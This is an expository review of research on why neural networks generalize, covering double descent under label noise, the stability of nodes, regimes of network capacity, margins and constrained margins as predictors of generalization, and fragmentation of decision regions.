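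Theunissen then corrupted half of the samples. Networks fitted the rotated, inverted images at around the same time as the clean ones, as the hypothesis predicts, since those images still resemble one another. They fitted samples with random pixels or wrong labels very late. Mislabeled images tended to have negative scores, which Theunissen takes as a sign that learning them harms generalization.

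But a correlation doesn't show which sample affected the other, or whether either did. Early in training, a network that gets better at recognizing 3s also gets worse at fitting a 3 mislabeled as an 8, and that alone could make the score negative. Similarly, a training image whose loss falls early will correlate with test images whose losses fall early, whether or not it helped the network learn them. Leaving the early images out of the training set would test more directly whether they help.

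Independent research supports the order itself. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024), Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied seven networks on image, text and 3D data. The networks first discarded complex patterns in favor of ones that involve few input variables. They later learned increasingly complex patterns, which generalize less well to new data.

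### Losing and relearning clean samples

With 50% wrong labels, the networks seemed to break the rule by fitting many typical clean images very late, at about the same time as the mislabeled ones. This was because Theunissen's way of recording the time counted an image as late if a network learned it early, began to misclassify it and then learned it again. Theunissen therefore counted how many samples each network classified correctly for the first time at each checkpoint, how many it began to misclassify, and how many it refitted.

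With structured input corruption, nearly all the refitting happened early, while test error was still settling. With Gaussian corruption, networks kept fitting random images long after test error had leveled off, but refitted few clean images at that stage. With label corruption, there was a quiet period, after which the networks lost and regained large numbers of clean images just as they fitted the wrong labels and test error rose.

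This comparison is the best evidence in the chapter because it separates late fitting from overlap with clean samples, which usually go together. Networks fit random pixels and wrong labels equally late, so lateness alone cannot cause the damage. But mislabeled samples overlap more with clean ones. A mislabeled 3 shares many nodes with clean 3s, so a weight change that fits the wrong label also alters the response to clean 3s.

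Most of these counts come from checkpoints spaced increasingly far apart, which can lump many events together. To check this, Theunissen tracked one network at every update. Losses and regains still increased as test error rose, but the apparent burst of newly fitted wrong labels almost disappeared.

### Which nodes keep their early weights

Refitting can explain why error rises. To explain why it falls again, Theunissen trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST with 25% wrong labels, at eight widths from 16 to 2,048 nodes. The four narrowest could not fit the whole training set. Test error peaked near width 128, where the network misclassified 0.022% of its training samples, about 12 out of 55,000. The two narrowest networks ended with a training error near 25%, roughly the share of wrong labels, and their test error rose little during training.

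Theunissen compared the direction of each node's weights throughout training with their direction when the network generalized best. At widths of 256 and 512, many nodes moved far from that direction as the network fitted wrong labels. At 1,024 and 2,048, more of them stayed close, test error rose less and the second descent was clearer. Theunissen concludes that wide networks can fit the wrong labels without overwriting everything they learned from clean samples, and that the nodes that kept what they had learned let test error fall again.

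The nodes that stayed closest to their best state were those least sensitive to corruption, according to this score:

$$s_{\text{corr}}(j)=\sum_c \frac{\tilde n_{cj}}{n_j}\cdot\frac{\tilde n_{cj}}{\tilde N_c}$$

Here $\tilde n_{cj}$ has the same meaning as in the polarization score, $n_j$ is the size of the node's whole sample set, and $\tilde N_c$ is the number of corrupted samples of class $c$ in the training set.

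This score is flawed because it depends on how often a node is active. At 25% noise, a node whose activity is unrelated to class or corruption scores 0.25 if it is active for every sample and 0.025 if it is active for a tenth of them. A node can therefore look insensitive to corruption simply because it is rarely active, and such a node also receives few weight updates. Inactivity could explain part of the stability, and comparing nodes with equally large sample sets would show how much.

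The evidence is also correlational. Theunissen did not freeze the stable nodes during training or return the overwritten nodes to their best state to see whether test error dropped. Either experiment would test whether the surviving nodes cause the second descent.

### Four regimes of capacity

Theunissen applies the same reasoning to network size and distinguishes four regimes. One can recognize them by whether the network fits its whole training set and whether test error rises during training.

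| Regime | Fits every training sample | Test error rises during training | Effect of adding nodes | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoparameterized | No | No | Helps | Unlikely to help |
| Pre-critically parameterized | No | Yes | Can hurt | Likely to help |
| Post-critically parameterized | Yes | Yes | Helps | Usually helps |
| Hyperparameterized | Yes | No | Helps, with diminishing returns | Unnecessary |

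In the first regime, a network has only enough capacity to learn features that many samples share. In the second, it can also fit some of the odd samples, but doing so degrades what it learned earlier. In the third, it can fit all of them with less degradation, and in the fourth with almost none.

To illustrate the regimes, Theunissen trained networks with one hidden layer for 1,000 epochs. On CIFAR10, widths from 2 to 20 fell into the first regime, 40 to 80 into the second, and 200 and 400 into the third, while wider networks reached the fourth. There was a slight peak in error near width 80. Clean MNIST showed no visible peak. On FMNIST with 20% wrong labels the peak was very clear, but even a width of 10,000 was too small to reach the fourth regime.

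The scheme is useful for describing a network after training, but it does not predict where the boundaries between regimes will fall for a new dataset. It also defines the regimes using the same curves the theory is supposed to explain.

### Error and average loss

The second descent over epochs is usually small, and Theunissen saw it only in the error, which counts wrong answers. Average loss, which also depends on the network's confidence in each answer, did not fall a second time during training, and Theunissen knew of no published case where it had. Across network sizes, however, double descent is clearer in average loss than in error.

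Davel's group had already studied how validation loss and accuracy can rise together. Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, trained 95 networks on 5,000 clean MNIST images. In small networks, validation loss rose and accuracy fell, as expected from overfitting. In larger networks, both tended to rise.

For example, suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, giving the right class a probability of 0.7 on those and 0.2 on the other ten. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.48. After more training, it classifies 92 correctly, giving the right class a probability of 0.99 on those but only 0.0001 on the other eight. Its accuracy has improved, but its average loss has risen to 0.75.

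This is close to what Venter and colleagues found for individual images. Loss kept falling for the vast majority and climbed for a small minority, which stayed largely the same throughout training. Some weights grew at the same time, probably to fit unusual training samples. A rise in average loss is therefore poor evidence that a network has become worse at classifying, and it could hide a second descent in error. The rise in loss does not make the small descent in error any larger or explain its cause.

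Average loss can fall a second time. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained an MLP with six hidden layers for 100,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. The network fitted only clean samples for about 100 epochs, then began to fit the wrong labels while test loss rose. After about 7,000 epochs, test loss began to fall again. Theunissen's runs may have been too short to show this second fall.

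### Separate paths or local exceptions

Kubo and colleagues also provide the closest later test of the group's idea. For each class, they averaged the activations of correctly labeled images, did the same for mislabeled images of the same kind of object, and measured the angle between the two averages. In later layers, this angle grew as the networks learned the wrong labels. Much like Theunissen, they conclude that one part of the network learns the general pattern while the rest fits the noise.

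However, a mid-sized network with four hidden layers separated the two groups about as well and had no second descent in a million epochs, so separation is not sufficient for a second descent. Some separation is unavoidable, since a network that gives two images of frogs different labels must respond to them differently by its last hidden layer.

Gu and colleagues found almost the opposite. For each mislabeled image, they identified the most common class among the nearest clean images in the network's last hidden layer. In networks wider than the interpolation threshold, this was more often the image's true class, and the share of images for which the two matched closely followed test accuracy. A mislabeled 3, for example, sat among other 3s, and the network fitted its wrong label as a local exception. Kubo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Gu's fully connected networks being much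 smaller. It is still unclear whether larger networks do better because they process noisy samples along separate paths or because they confine each exception to a small area.

### Variance at the interpolation threshold

The usual explanation for the model-wise peak is variance, which is how much a model's predictions depend on chance details in its training data. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, so two points determine it. If the points lie at $x = 0$ and $x = 0.1$, an error of 0.1 in the second label changes the slope by 1 and the prediction at $x = 10$ by 10. Similarly, a model at the interpolation threshold is barely flexible enough to fit its data. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training may select a smoother one, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

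Hastie and colleagues worked out the size of the effect for linear regression. Take $n$ samples with $p$ independent features of equal scale, and let $\gamma = p/n$. If training picks the solution with the smallest weights, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds the following to the squared test error when $n$ and $p$ are large:

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\sigma^2 \ \text{ for } \gamma<1, \qquad \frac{1}{\gamma-1}\,\sigma^2 \ \text{ for } \gamma>1$$

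This is $9\sigma^2$ when $\gamma = 0.9$, $10\sigma^2$ when $\gamma = 1.1$, and only $0.11\sigma^2$ when $\gamma = 10$.

If variance also causes the peak in neural networks, averaging several of them should reduce it, because mistakes that differ between networks partly cancel. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) reports that, with 20% wrong labels, the test loss of individual networks peaked near the threshold, while that of an ensemble trained with a noisy form of gradient descent did not. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), mathematicians can derive the peak rigorously for linear and kernel models but not yet for nonlinear deep networks.

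Refitting is compatible with this explanation, and may be how variance arises in a network that has just enough nodes. But linear regression has the same peak without any hidden nodes, and one can calculate its solution directly, without training on samples in any order. So neither specialized nodes nor sample order is necessary for model-wise double descent, though they may shape it in ReLU networks.

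### Features learned at different speeds

The main rival account of epoch-wise double descent is that networks learn some features faster than others. Each group of features has its own error curve, and the sum of two such curves can fall, rise and fall again. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) built a solvable model in which some informative features are slow to learn, and found that double descent requires a critical amount of noise. They removed it by deleting the slow features from the input, but this made generalization worse. They also removed it by changing the training dynamics, and the networks then generalized as well as or better than they did with standard training. According to *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021), Heckel and Yilmaz also eliminated double descent by choosing separate learning rates for different weights.

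Interventions like these are stronger evidence than Theunissen's correlations. Epoch-wise double descent can also arise in two-layer linear networks, and *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) derives a necessary condition for it there. Linear nodes have no off state, so this form of double descent does not depend on ReLU sample sets either.

The two accounts agree that timing matters but disagree about what causes the second descent. In Stephenson and Lee's model it comes from useful features that are learned late, and in Theunissen's from useful features that survive from early training. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Two Speeds of Learning*, where they trained a fresh linear classifier on a network's last hidden layer at different points in training. While the network's own test accuracy fell, the fresh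 classifier's accuracy held steady at a higher level, so useful information had survived, as Theunissen would expect. But two other findings don't fit either account neatly: the classes became harder to separate robustly in that layer, and during the recovery, wrong labels increasingly drove the updates to the final layer.

When Chou and colleagues removed the label noise, the double descent disappeared, and they attribute it to an unusual training recipe. Model-wise double descent may also have limited practical importance. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because standard practices such as early stopping prevent it.

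## How far individual samples lie from the decision boundary

Gu and colleagues' results suggest that a large network fits a wrong label as a small local exception. If so, the exception should be visible in the shape of the network's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest output. Davel's group has studied this boundary mainly by measuring each sample's margin, the shortest distance the sample must move before the network changes its prediction.

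If a training image of a 3 has a margin of 2, the network gives the same answer for every image within a distance of 2, including any new 3 that close, so it is reasonable to expect large margins to go with good generalization. Theory supports this for support vector machines, an older type of classifier, but deep networks have curved boundaries in a space of many dimensions, which makes the analysis much harder.

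### Measuring the margin

Researchers usually average margins over a training set. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, asked whether individual samples follow the average. For a sample $x$ that the network assigns to class $i$, they searched for the nearest point $\hat{x}$ at which another class $j$ has the same output:

$$m(x)=\min_{j\neq i}\ \min_{\hat{x}}\ \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad f_i(\hat{x})=f_j(\hat{x})$$

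Here $f_i$ is the network's output for class $i$, and the distance is the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of pixel values. The researchers accepted a point if the two outputs differed by no more than 0.001. With ten classes, each sample needs nine searches, so the study ran about 8.9 million searches per dataset, spread over 240 processor cores.

They trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 100 to 10,000 nodes on MNIST, and convolutional networks of various widths on CIFAR10. Some networks had clean training data, while others had wrong labels or random-pixel images in 20% of the training set for MNIST and 10% for CIFAR10. Nearly all the networks fitted their training sets completely. The researchers measured how far 10,000 training samples lay from each network's decision boundary, leaving out any that the network misclassified.

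Average margins grew with network size for every kind of sample, as did validation accuracy. Within the same network, corrupted samples had smaller margins than clean ones. Wrong labels also greatly reduced the margins of nearby clean samples, whereas random-pixel images had little effect on clean samples' margins, and no effect in large MNIST networks.

This agrees with the group's earlier view that random images don't affect predictions on clean data. It doesn't show that separate nodes are responsible, because a boundary around a random image far from the digits need not pass near them, however the network produces that boundary.

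### Close neighbors with different labels

Theunissen and colleagues explain the effect of wrong labels by the distances between samples. Suppose a sample of the digit 3 is at a distance of 2 from another 3 and 6 from the nearest 8. With correct labels, its margin can be as large as 6. If the other 3 is mislabeled as an 8 and the network fits both samples, the boundary has to pass between them. Their margins can then add up to at most 2, so the wrong label shrinks the margin of the correctly labeled sample as well as that of the mislabeled one.

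The mislabeled 3 usually lies closer to the decision boundary, because most of its neighbors are correctly labeled 3s, which now count as a different class. A clean 3 is affected only if one of its close neighbors is mislabeled.

To check the explanation, the researchers took the 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabeled samples with the smallest margins in one of the largest MNIST networks. Those with the very smallest margins tended to lie close to samples from the other group. The pattern was less clear on CIFAR10.

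A later test weakened the explanation. Mouton's doctoral thesis, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), which Davel and Theunissen supervised, compared each sample's margin with its distance to the nearest differently labeled sample. In the largest networks trained with wrong labels, a straight-line fit on that distance accounted for only 17% of the variation in margins on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR10. Margins were about ten times smaller than the distance allowed. The distance to that neighbor therefore limits the margin, but something else largely determines its size.

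### Distant noise

The small margins of random-pixel images need a different explanation, because on MNIST each of these images lay at least 10 units from any sample with a different label, which left room for a very large margin. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that once the network has memorized such a distant image, there is little benefit in moving the boundary farther away. As evidence, they note that the margins of these images varied little within a network. But networks also fit random images late, which leaves less time for the margins to grow, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

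On CIFAR10, random images did more harm than in the group's 2020 paper. Networks trained on data containing 10% random images had a noticeably higher validation error than networks trained on clean data. The random images had margins about as small as those of mislabeled images. The researchers conclude that random images are closer to real photographs than to handwritten digits, and their distance measurements support this.

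Some of the harm may also come from having less real data. Each random image replaced a real one, so these networks had 10% fewer photographs to learn from, which probably matters more on a hard task. Training networks on the remaining 90% alone would show how much of the harm comes from the missing data. Whatever the cause, the finding that a network can fit random images with almost no harm does not fully extend from simple images to natural ones.

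### Why an average can mislead

Suppose two networks classify new digits equally well, and clean samples have an average margin of 1 in both. The first was trained only on clean samples. The second was trained on a set that is 20% random images, which have an average margin of 0.5, so its overall average is 0.9. Ranking the networks by average margin would wrongly predict that the second generalizes worse. Mislabeled samples also lower the average, but the lower average then correctly predicts worse generalization.

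Theunissen and colleagues conclude that average margins give a fair comparison only if the networks have fitted a similar mix of samples. The margin distributions also had long tails, so a few samples with very large margins can raise the average.

### Ranking networks by their margins

In the noise experiments, networks trained on the same data differed only in width and random initialization. A harder test is the Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning benchmark, which began as a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. It has 550 trained convolutional networks, divided into eight tasks. The networks in each task share a dataset and general design but differ in settings such as depth, batch size and weight decay. A method must rank them by how well they generalize, using only their weights and training data.

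Mouton, Theunissen and Davel found in *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too* that ordinary margins predicted generalization poorly. They ranked networks by margin and scored the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of network pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The average over the eight tasks was 0.24, and on two tasks larger margins went with slightly worse accuracy. Mouton also tried two more precise ways of finding the boundary, but the averages were 0.26 and 0.19, so crude measurement was not the cause of the poor results.

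The researchers blame the direction of the search. Every MNIST training image has black pixels along its border. Brightening those pixels may change a network's answer, but no real digit looks like that, so the distance to such a point says little about new digits. They therefore allowed a sample to move only in the directions in which the training images vary most:

$$\hat{x}=x+\sum_{k=1}^{m}\beta_k p_k$$

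The $p_k$ are the first $m$ principal components of the training data, the perpendicular directions that account for the most variance, and the $\beta_k$ are the distances moved along them. A standard rule for choosing $m$ gave between three and eight directions, although even a small CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values. The resulting distance is the constrained margin. If $P$ is the matrix whose rows are the chosen directions, a first estimate is

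$$d(x)=\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\lVert(\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_j(x))\,P^{T}\rVert_2}$$

The numerator is the lead of class $i$ over class $j$, and the denominator is how fast that lead can shrink along the allowed directions. For example, let $f_1=3x_1$ and $f_2=4x_2$. At the point (4, 1), the outputs are 12 and 4, a lead of 8. If the point can move in any direction, the lead can shrink by $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ per unit of distance, so the ordinary margin is 8/5 = 1.6. If the data vary mainly along $x_1$ and the point can move only in that direction, the lead shrinks by 3 per unit, so the constrained margin is 8/3, or about 2.7. Real networks are not linear, so the researchers repeated the estimate in small steps until the distance stabilized.

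The table gives the rank correlations. The last column is for margins measured in a network's first hidden layer, which worked best of the hidden-layer options the researchers tried.

| Task | Images | Constrained margin | Ordinary margin | First hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 2 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 4 | CINIC10, with batch normalization | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
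| 5 | CINIC10, without batch normalization | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 6 | Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| 7 | Pets | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 8 | FMNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| 9 | CIFAR10, augmented | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Average | | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The competition's own score, which runs from 0 to 100, is stricter. It measures how much information a method provides about generalization beyond what the training settings already provide. On the four tasks held back for the final test, constrained margins averaged about 27, against 24 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The comparison leaves out a method that predicts generalization very well by generating an artificial test set and measuring accuracy on it, but that method does not link generalization to any property of the network.

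Mouton's thesis gives good evidence that the choice of directions matters. When the search used directions with less variance, the rankings got worse, and on Task 1 the correlation became negative. In the ordinary search, the directions that account for 70% of the variance in the images contributed only about 1% of the change needed to reach the boundary, while the many directions that together account for the last 1% of the variance contributed between 40% and 80%. This fits with the existence of adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but the network changes its answer.

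It may also help account for the unexplained variation in the noise experiments. Mouton suggests that a sample's margin may depend on how close other samples are in these low-variance directions, rather than on overall distance, but leaves this for future work.

A measure that predicts generalization does not necessarily cause it. The direct test would be to enlarge constrained margins during training and see whether accuracy improves. Mouton proposes this but did not try it. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues enlarged ordinary and hidden-layer margins during training. Their networks were more robust to noisy training labels, but Mouton and colleagues report that the method did not significantly improve test accuracy.

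### Where constrained margins fail

The worst result is on Task 5, which differs from Task 4 mainly in that its networks lack batch normalization. Using a quicker estimate, Mouton found that the correlation on Task 5 peaked at only 0.40, with 270 directions, whereas the other development tasks needed only two to five directions to reach their peaks. The reason is unknown.

Constrained margins are also weak at comparing networks of different depths. On Task 1, networks with two convolutional layers followed one curve and networks with six followed another, so the same constrained margin corresponded to different accuracies. Shallow networks seem to divide up the input space differently from deep ones.

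The method also assumes that the directions with the most variance help to tell the classes apart. Mouton gives a counterexample in which only one feature differs between the classes, 1 for one and −1 for the other, while the other features vary far more and carry no information about the class. A network could separate the classes perfectly, but the search would run almost parallel to the boundary and return a huge, meaningless distance. The good scores suggest that this is uncommon in natural images, but they are not evidence about other kinds of data.

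### Fragmented decision regions

A margin describes only the nearest piece of boundary. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, including Theunissen and Davel, looked at larger areas in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024), using a method that Somepalli and colleagues introduced in 2022. They picked three training images of the same class at random, took the plane through all three, and recorded the network's prediction at 2,500 evenly spaced points on it. Fragmentation is the number of separate connected regions in which the prediction stays the same. The count is 1 if the network predicts "cat" everywhere, and 4 if the "cat" area contains two islands of "dog" and one of "frog".

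The researchers averaged this count over 500 planes for convolutional networks of different widths, trained on CIFAR10 with either clean labels or 10% wrong labels. Fragmentation closely followed test error, peaking near the interpolation threshold and falling again in wider networks. It was higher in networks trained with wrong labels. It also tracked validation error during training and appeared in hidden layers, though less in deeper ones.

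On the benchmark's held-out tasks, the plain count averaged 17 on the competition's score. The researchers also measured the share of the plane assigned to a class other than that of the three images. In the cat example, if the islands cover 250 of the 2,500 points, this share is 10%. This measure averaged 26, close to the 27 for constrained margins, so the area of the wrong regions predicts generalization better than their number.

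The two approaches also score poorly on different tasks. On Task 1, constrained margins scored 39 and the plain count 3, while on Task 5 the plain count scored 31 and constrained margins 5. They seem to capture different properties of a network, and a combined measure might do better than either.

Mouton and colleagues do not know what causes fragmentation. They ruled out overall weight growth as a sufficient explanation. Wrong labels cannot be the only cause either, because networks trained on clean labels also fragmented most near the interpolation threshold. The planes pass through randomly chosen samples, so the results do not show whether the extra regions in the noisy networks surround memorized samples or lie elsewhere. Drawing planes through images known to be mislabeled could show this, and would also test whether larger networks confine each memorized sample to a smaller area.
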